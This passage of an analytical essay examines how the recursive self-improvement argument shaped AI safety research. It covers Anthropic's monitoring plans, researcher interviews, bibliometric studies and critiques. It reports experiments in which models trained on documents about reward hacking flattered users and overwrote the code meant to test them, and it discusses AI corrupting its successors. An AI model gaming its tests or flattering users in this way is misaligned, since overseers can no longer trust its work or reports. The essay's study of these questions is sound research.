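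The two statements are compatible because the policy applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. Counting expectations makes sense because benchmarks measure finished models, and by the time they show faster progress, the research that caused it is already over. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to test than a measurement. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR had to leave out some of the forecasts it had seen.

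METR's estimate of 1.9 also doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the confidence interval includes values above and below two and the baselines differ. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, while METR compares it with a period when AI may already have been helping a little. If AI was already helping then, METR's ratio understates the acceleration that counts toward the threshold. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after reading the assessment and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

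Anthropic's plans for this situation include "eyes on everything", its name for recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and risk reports that outsiders review. It wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them on its own.

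The measures Zinner lists would make it more likely that somebody notices an AI corrupting its successors, the danger Ord thought could arise even if RSI were slow. None of them is a pause, and they do less about the speed of RSI. If research outpaces the people checking it, better records help only if somebody, or some trustworthy AI, has time to read them.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about how AI might automate AI research and what could go wrong. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were in universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

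Most interviewees worried about self-improvement because it would make other dangers arrive sooner. In 18 interviews, people said it would amplify every other risk, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six raised the concentration of power, and six raised the loss of jobs or human relevance.

Interviewees expressed technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power, and five mentioned limits on data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI can easily produce many. Yang later made a similar point to Schlak about verification.

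Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would need a breakthrough. Everyone at the leading companies reported regular internal discussions of the subject, which their managers encouraged, but one doctoral student said that raising it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company staff argued that they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. Some company staff acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave universities for laboratories, so the difference in opinion may be as much a cause of where people work as a result of it.

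Because of how the participants were recruited, 20 out of 25 can't be read as the share of AI researchers who hold this view. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, some of them from a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who publish on a subject or attend workshops about it are more likely than others to think it important. Field and colleagues also looked for critics, which may have reduced the bias, but nobody can tell by how much.

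The figure is even less certain because 157 of the people invited didn't take part. If none of them held the majority's view, 20 of the 182 invitees would hold it, or 11%. If all of them held it, the figure would be 97%. This range applies only to the people invited, not to AI researchers in general.

The interviews may have influenced participants' answers. Before asking about risks, the interviewers asked participants whether they had read *AI 2027* and described the scenario to those who didn't know it. They also supplied a definition of an intelligence explosion. A participant who had never thought about automated AI research would therefore have heard a vivid account of it before being asked how worrying it was. This was useful for exploring people's reasoning, which was the purpose of the study, but it makes the count less reliable. Field classified the interviews alone or with help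 from the AI model Claude, and nobody measured whether a second person would have classified them the same way.

Some of the other counts are hard to reconcile. Field and colleagues write in their summary that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep AI with advanced research abilities for internal or government use, but in the body of the paper they put it at half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question. Either figure implies that many participants thought outsiders would not see the most important systems.

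Participants disagreed about whether governments should set red lines. One former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all favoured some transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far AI has automated research. METR's access to Anthropic a year later was a voluntary version of this, and the redactions show its main limitation.

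### Texts about dangerous AI as training data

The argument may also affect AI systems directly. Language models learn from web text that includes stories, forum posts and papers about machines that deceive or overthrow their makers. From this text, a model learns how people expect an AI to behave, and it may act on those expectations once its developers train it to answer as an AI assistant. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a 2025 essay, which suggested that warnings about AI might be making models behave worse.

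Nathan Hu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested a narrow version of the idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. They generated one set of documents describing Claude as prone to reward hacking and another saying it never does this. Neither set included demonstrations of the behaviour. After further training on the first set, models flattered users more and occasionally overwrote the code meant to test their work. Training on the second set did not have these effects. Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the worst behaviour, but some subtler effects remained.

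That experiment started from models already trained on ordinary web text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. They then tested the models in situations where an AI could behave well or badly. The standard model chose the bad option 45% of the time. Adding many artificial documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate, while adding documents about AI behaving well lowered it to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful and safe reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

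The two experiments make it likely that what a model reads about AI affects how it behaves, but they are weaker evidence about the texts in this history. The researchers wrote documents for the experiments and used them in large quantities, whereas Good's paper and the works it influenced are a tiny part of the web. The documents were about misbehaviour in general or reward hacking, so the experiments do not show what effect reading about an intelligence explosion has by itself. The largest commercial models are also far bigger than those Tice and colleagues trained and go through much more safety training, which could weaken the effect.

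If the effect does carry over, developers could leave warnings about AI out of the training data without asking people to stop publishing them, though a model that had never read about how AI can go wrong might be less useful for safety research. They could also add many more accounts of AI behaving well, which is how Tice and colleagues reduced the rate to 9%.

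## Did this history decide which risks were studied?

Critics worry more about the argument's effect on researchers than about its effect on language models. They claim that AI safety researchers inherited a story about one system suddenly improving itself, and therefore concentrated on controlling a single superintelligence. Critics say the researchers neglected the harms AI already causes, the slow loss of human influence, the concentration of power, and the effects that many AI systems might have on one another.

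Counting papers can show whether a subject received little attention. The claim that this history caused the neglect is much harder to establish.

Whether AI safety has neglected present harms also depends on whom the term includes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss the simple view that any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field. On that view, a study of biased hiring software is AI safety research, and the field has not neglected present harms. But they point out that safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field in ways that don't fit this view. The charge of neglect makes more sense as a claim about the narrower community that grew up around Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the laboratories.

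### When research on each risk began

Only some of the older texts were about a single machine. Butler imagined a slow decline, Jones two allied computers, Cade a world dictatorship and Hanson many competing systems. People who knew this history could have taken up any of these ideas, so the critics have to show that Good's argument kept them from doing so.

Research on present harms began before the Singularity Institute existed. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a study of bias in computer systems in 1996, and the field grew quickly once companies began using machine learning to make decisions about people. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The two main conferences on AI ethics started the same year.

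Interactions among AI systems became a safety topic in about 2020. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists papers from 2020 and 2021 by Allan Dafoe and colleagues among the first on "cooperative AI", which mainly aims to build AI that helps people and machines solve problems of cooperation. It also cites a 2006 paper by Mogul on failures that emerge only when several systems interact, though those systems were not advanced AI. According to the 2025 paper, most other surveys of AI risk deal with individual systems. Dafoe knew the story of a single superintelligence from working at Bostrom's institute, but he still studied many systems at once.

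Researchers turned to the slow loss of human influence later. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power or making a single leap in ability. Employers and governments treat people reasonably well partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, they need people less, and people have less power to correct them. The paper builds on earlier studies of separate areas, including Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) and Brinkmann and colleagues (2023). The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had posted a similar account in January 2024, distinguishing "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones. Paul Christiano had described a slow loss of control in a 2019 forum post, "What failure looks like".

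*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, cites accounts of sudden takeover going back to Yudkowsky in 2008, but the gradual accounts it names all date from 2025. Even if Christiano's post counts as the first gradual account, it came 11 years after Yudkowsky's, although Butler had published the idea in 1863. This delay is the best evidence that the inherited story affected what people studied.

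Work on the concentration of power has no clear starting date. Musk and Altman worried in 2015 that one company might control superintelligence, and in 2018 Dafoe's research agenda for AI governance listed lasting totalitarian rule as an extreme risk. Detailed work on how a small group could use AI to stage a coup appeared only in April 2025, in a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Bostrom's 2014 book had discussed a single project taking over the world, but mostly as a question of what goals the machine would have. A machine that obeys a would-be dictator is a different problem, and research on making AI do what its owner wants could make it worse.

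### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, examines how the safety community passes on its ideas. It describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, which is sustained by four activities. Web forums and career advice bring people in, forecasts give estimates of how soon advanced AI may arrive, research papers turn safety concerns into technical problems, and prize competitions draw in outsiders.

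They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus society, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a technology company to reduce AI risk and follows the community's forums in the evenings. By the time the student chooses a research problem, others have already explained which problems matter. An argument from 1965 could plausibly influence a research agenda decades later in this way, even if the student has never heard of Good.

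Ahmed's interest grew in 2022, when the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, brought in a large amount of new money. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she said that some professors had used the fund's money to take time off from teaching without asking what ideas lay behind it. She also kept meeting people who said they did not agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

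Ahmed and her colleagues show how the community reproduces its ideas, but they did not study a comparable community in depth. Every research field has textbooks, advisers, prizes and gossip, and AI ethics has its own conferences and reading lists. Only a comparison with another field could show that the community's practices made safety researchers unusually narrow. The forums also carried dissent, including Christiano's 2019 post, which reached its readers through the same channels as the story it departed from.

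The community's separation from universities may have made it slower to change. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) built their own intellectual ecosystem, which avoided academia's burdens but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. An economist or political scientist reviewing papers on superintelligence might have asked earlier what would happen to wages or elections as AI advanced toward it.

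### What safety researchers published

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to find out what safety research was about. They searched two large databases in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and sorted the results into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples that cause an image classifier to fail. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", included papers on machines that modify their own code and on how to contain a superintelligence.

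This counts against the claim of neglect, because the subject that supposedly crowded out the others was itself a small part of the published research. But the result depends partly on the search terms, which were words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is a standard term in statistics for methods that cope with outliers, and many of the engineers who wrote those papers had probably never thought of themselves as part of AI safety. The review also leaves out the forums and most preprints (papers posted online before peer review), where the community around Yudkowsky and Bostrom did much of its work.

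In their next study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) added 1,397 papers from 35 laboratories and other organisations, and from some individual researchers. They compared the resulting 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, with 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences. One of them read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it up to three risks.

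| Risk assigned to the paper | Safety papers, out of 1,780 |
|---|---|
| Poor choices in designing the model (the most common) | 282 |
| Instrumental goals, such as survival or acquiring resources | 120 |
| Harms that accumulate across society | 114 |
| Conflicting goals among several AI agents | 66 |
| Poor coordination among several AI agents | 66 |
| Recursive self-improvement | 37 |
| Resistance to being shut down | 34 |
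| Political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups | 20 |

Accumulating harms appear in three times as many papers as recursive self-improvement, but a fairer comparison would include other parts of the older argument. The six labels closest to that argument, which range from self-improvement to AI that fakes good behaviour during training, cover at most 251 papers, or 14%. The labels for accumulating harms, interactions among agents and coups cover at most 314, or 18%. The true totals are lower because some papers have more than one of these labels. By this count, safety researchers had neglected coups, but not accumulating harms or interactions among agents, by July 2025, when the collection ends.

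The comparison is rough. Much of the work on multiple agents is ordinary research on games and robots, unrelated to the risks of advanced AI. The choice of organisations also affects the totals, since the 35 include the Cooperative AI Foundation, which exists to support work on cooperation. Kasirzadeh had helped establish accumulating harm as a category and may have recognised it more readily than another reader would. A total for all years also cannot show when attention shifted. If most of those 114 papers came out after 2023, they would fit the view that the subject had been neglected until then.

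Titles and abstracts may also hide why researchers chose a subject. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) opens by observing that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. Yet *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already restated concerns it shared with Bostrom as problems for a cleaning robot. Fear of superintelligence might have prompted a paper about such a robot, but counting the paper's terms would not reveal the connection.

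### Two fields that seldom write together

If the inherited story narrowed the safety field, safety researchers should have had little contact with those who study present harms. Roytburg and Miller tested this with 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used 216 keywords to class each paper as safety, ethics or mixed, and mapped co-authorships. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field.

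Safety and ethics were almost the same size, with 2,874 and 2,959 papers respectively, and another 609 papers mixed the two. So machine-learning research as a whole was not ignoring present harms in favour of superintelligence. But the choice of conferences partly explains this balance, because two of the twelve specialise in ethics and may have supplied up to half of the ethics papers.

The 83.1% figure also describes only how often pure safety authors and pure ethics authors work within their own group. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. These percentages combine to give exactly 83.1% if the calculation leaves out every link that involves a mixed author. Mixed authors made up 51% of the network (2,328 of 4,564).

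Even so, the separation between the pure groups is real. If authors in these groups had chosen collaborators without regard to field, only about half of their links would have stayed within one field. The classification may count too many authors as mixed, since a few keywords are enough to qualify and people who publish more have more chances to use them. Among all 20,690 authors, including those with a single paper, only 18% were mixed.

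Roytburg and Miller's best-known finding is weaker. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their results table is about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. In most co-author networks a few prolific people connect everybody else, so this result is hardly evidence of a divide. Better evidence is that a chain of five collaborations could connect only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

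Because the study maps co-authors and not citations, it also misses influence through reading. It leaves out preprints, journals and forums, where the two groups often argue. It starts in 2020, long after the safety community had formed, so it cannot show what caused the separation it describes.

The fields show signs of moving closer together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of titles and abstracts year by year, and found that safety papers were becoming more like the average ethics paper. They warn that this may only be because researchers who use AI to polish their prose are starting to sound alike.

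### Gebru and Torres on the field's ideology

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation in their 2024 paper "The TESCREAL Bundle". The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four are beliefs in enhancing humans, spreading minds through space and creating superintelligence. Rationalism and effective altruism are communities devoted to reasoning well and doing the most good, and longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement, and that companies use the language of safety to escape accountability while their systems harm marginalised people and centralise power.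 DAIR, Gebru's research institute, summarises the thesis on a page also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that profit is at most half the reason the leading AI companies exist. Google and Microsoft invested to make money, but in Torres's view the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic acted on the movement's ideas. Without those ideas, Torres said, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now".

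DeepMind's founding supports part of Torres's claim, especially in Legg's case and in the company's first large investment. But Hassabis and Google had other reasons to pursue AI, so Torres's "almost certainly" is too strong. A safer claim is that people would have talked about AGI later, and perhaps under another name.

Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label treats people with very different views as one movement. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions an outsider might miss, such as that AI will largely determine the future, and compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both take voting for granted. But many people worry about advanced AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle the galaxy.

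Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they care about the distant future, because they and their children could die. This is a good answer to the charge that concern about extinction requires an unusual philosophy, but a poor answer to the claim that other risks were neglected, because people also learn their factual beliefs from a community. If members hear many detailed accounts of sudden takeover and few of gradual decline, they may think takeover is more likely for that reason alone.

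Other critics use the origin of the idea to dismiss it. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, quotes a Washington Post article that traced the danger to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". An idea's origin, good or bad, does not settle whether it is true. Even if eugenicists had inspired every paper on superintelligence, machines that pursue the wrong goals could still be dangerous.

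The worry also has more than one origin. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Turing had given much the same warning on the radio in 1951. Neither man belonged to any of the communities in Gebru and Torres's acronym, most of which did not yet exist.

How a field chose its priorities affects how much we should trust them. If researchers chose to study the control of superintelligence after comparing many risks, their choice is some evidence that it is the most important one. The number of researchers who chose it is little evidence of its importance if they did so because it was the first danger they read about. An arts and humanities expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made this point about the "wonderful stories"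 in books by Bostrom and Tegmark, saying that the stories make the danger easy to discuss but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics also complain that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

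Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not make them consistently less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first experiment, it slightly raised their rating of AI's capacity for immediate harm. People in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

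In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not appear in the larger third experiment, so it was probably due to chance.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public forget about present harms. But the claim of neglect is about people such as funders and researchers, whom the experiments don't test. A participant can rate both dangers highly, whereas a foundation that spends a million dollars on one cannot spend it on the other. A researcher may also have read about superintelligence for ten years rather than five minutes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, taking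 the result as evidence against distraction in individuals while leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Some critics argue that talk of extinction produces hype and investment, which in turn push present harms aside. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of this argument. The release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Companies also have reasons to take immediate harms seriously, since a chatbot that insults customers damages the brand.

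### Money, conferences and what people could study

Funding is the most obvious rival explanation. Hendrix's guest Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, said that organisations linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress, which leaves less room for other views. Neither of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's studies measures funding. But the inherited story may have influenced the field partly through grants, since Musk recommended Bostrom's book and then paid for safety research.

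The collapse of FTX in November 2022 cut off grants for reasons unrelated to anyone's research, so it offers a way to test whether money decided what people studied. If it did, researchers who lost FTX grants should have changed subject more often than similar researchers with other funders. If they kept working on the same problems for less pay, their beliefs probably mattered more.

Conferences may have discouraged the neglected subjects too. Machine-learning reviewers like a new method that beats old ones on a measurable task. Bias in a classifier and robustness to noise fit that format, but the slow decline of parliaments does not. The researchers who wrote the ethics papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection mostly did not inherit Good's argument. Yet of 1,770 papers, 843 dealt with bias in automated decisions and only 15 with falling wages, displaced workers or mass unemployment.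 Researchers in a field with a quite different history also wrote little about slow economic change, so the story of a sudden explosion cannot be the whole reason for the neglect.

The pattern is different for research on power. The ethics collection has 75 papers on companies capturing regulation, while the safety collection has 20 on political destabilisation and coups. These are different problems, but the gap fits the claim of neglect because it suggests that safety researchers paid less attention than ethics researchers to who controls AI.

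Even critics of the industry had trouble publishing on power in computing venues. Jenna Burrell and Metcalf edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's paper and Gebru and Torres's, and they collected papers that had been hard to publish elsewhere. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had in effect told authors not to name power or had found the work too negative about the community. This is the editors' account of their own contributors' rejections, and the reviewers might describe them differently. Some conferences publish rejected submissions with their reviews, which would allow a better test. The conferences are to blame if reviewers turned down many papers on power or gradual decline, but if researchers rarely submitted such papers, the cause came before peer review.

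A third explanation is that researchers couldn't study some subjects until the technology existed. Nobody could run experiments on hundreds of language-model agents working together before there were such agents. This probably explains much of the recent growth in research on interacting systems. If so, that research should have grown at about the same time among economists and roboticists who had never read Bostrom.

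But technology cannot explain the late arrival of *Gradual Disempowerment* or the study of AI-enabled coups. Both rest mainly on arguments about institutions, which somebody could have written in 2005. Yudkowsky and Bostrom theorised about how to control a superintelligence without having one to study. Capable models may have made a slow transition easier to imagine, as people watched AI enter ordinary offices without taking over the world. If so, the inherited story had influenced what people thought worth theorising about, and experience corrected it.

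To measure that influence, we would need to know what researchers had read before they chose their subjects. The interviews by Field and colleagues recorded opinions about self-improvement, but not how each person had come to hold them. Applications to safety training programmes that include a statement of research interests would be more useful, because they are dated and applicants write them before joining the community. The claim would have much stronger support if people who came to the field through *Superintelligence* went on to study single systems, while people with similar skills who came from economics or political science went on to study institutions. If both groups worked on the same problems within a year or two, the jobs and grants on offer would explain their choices better than the books.
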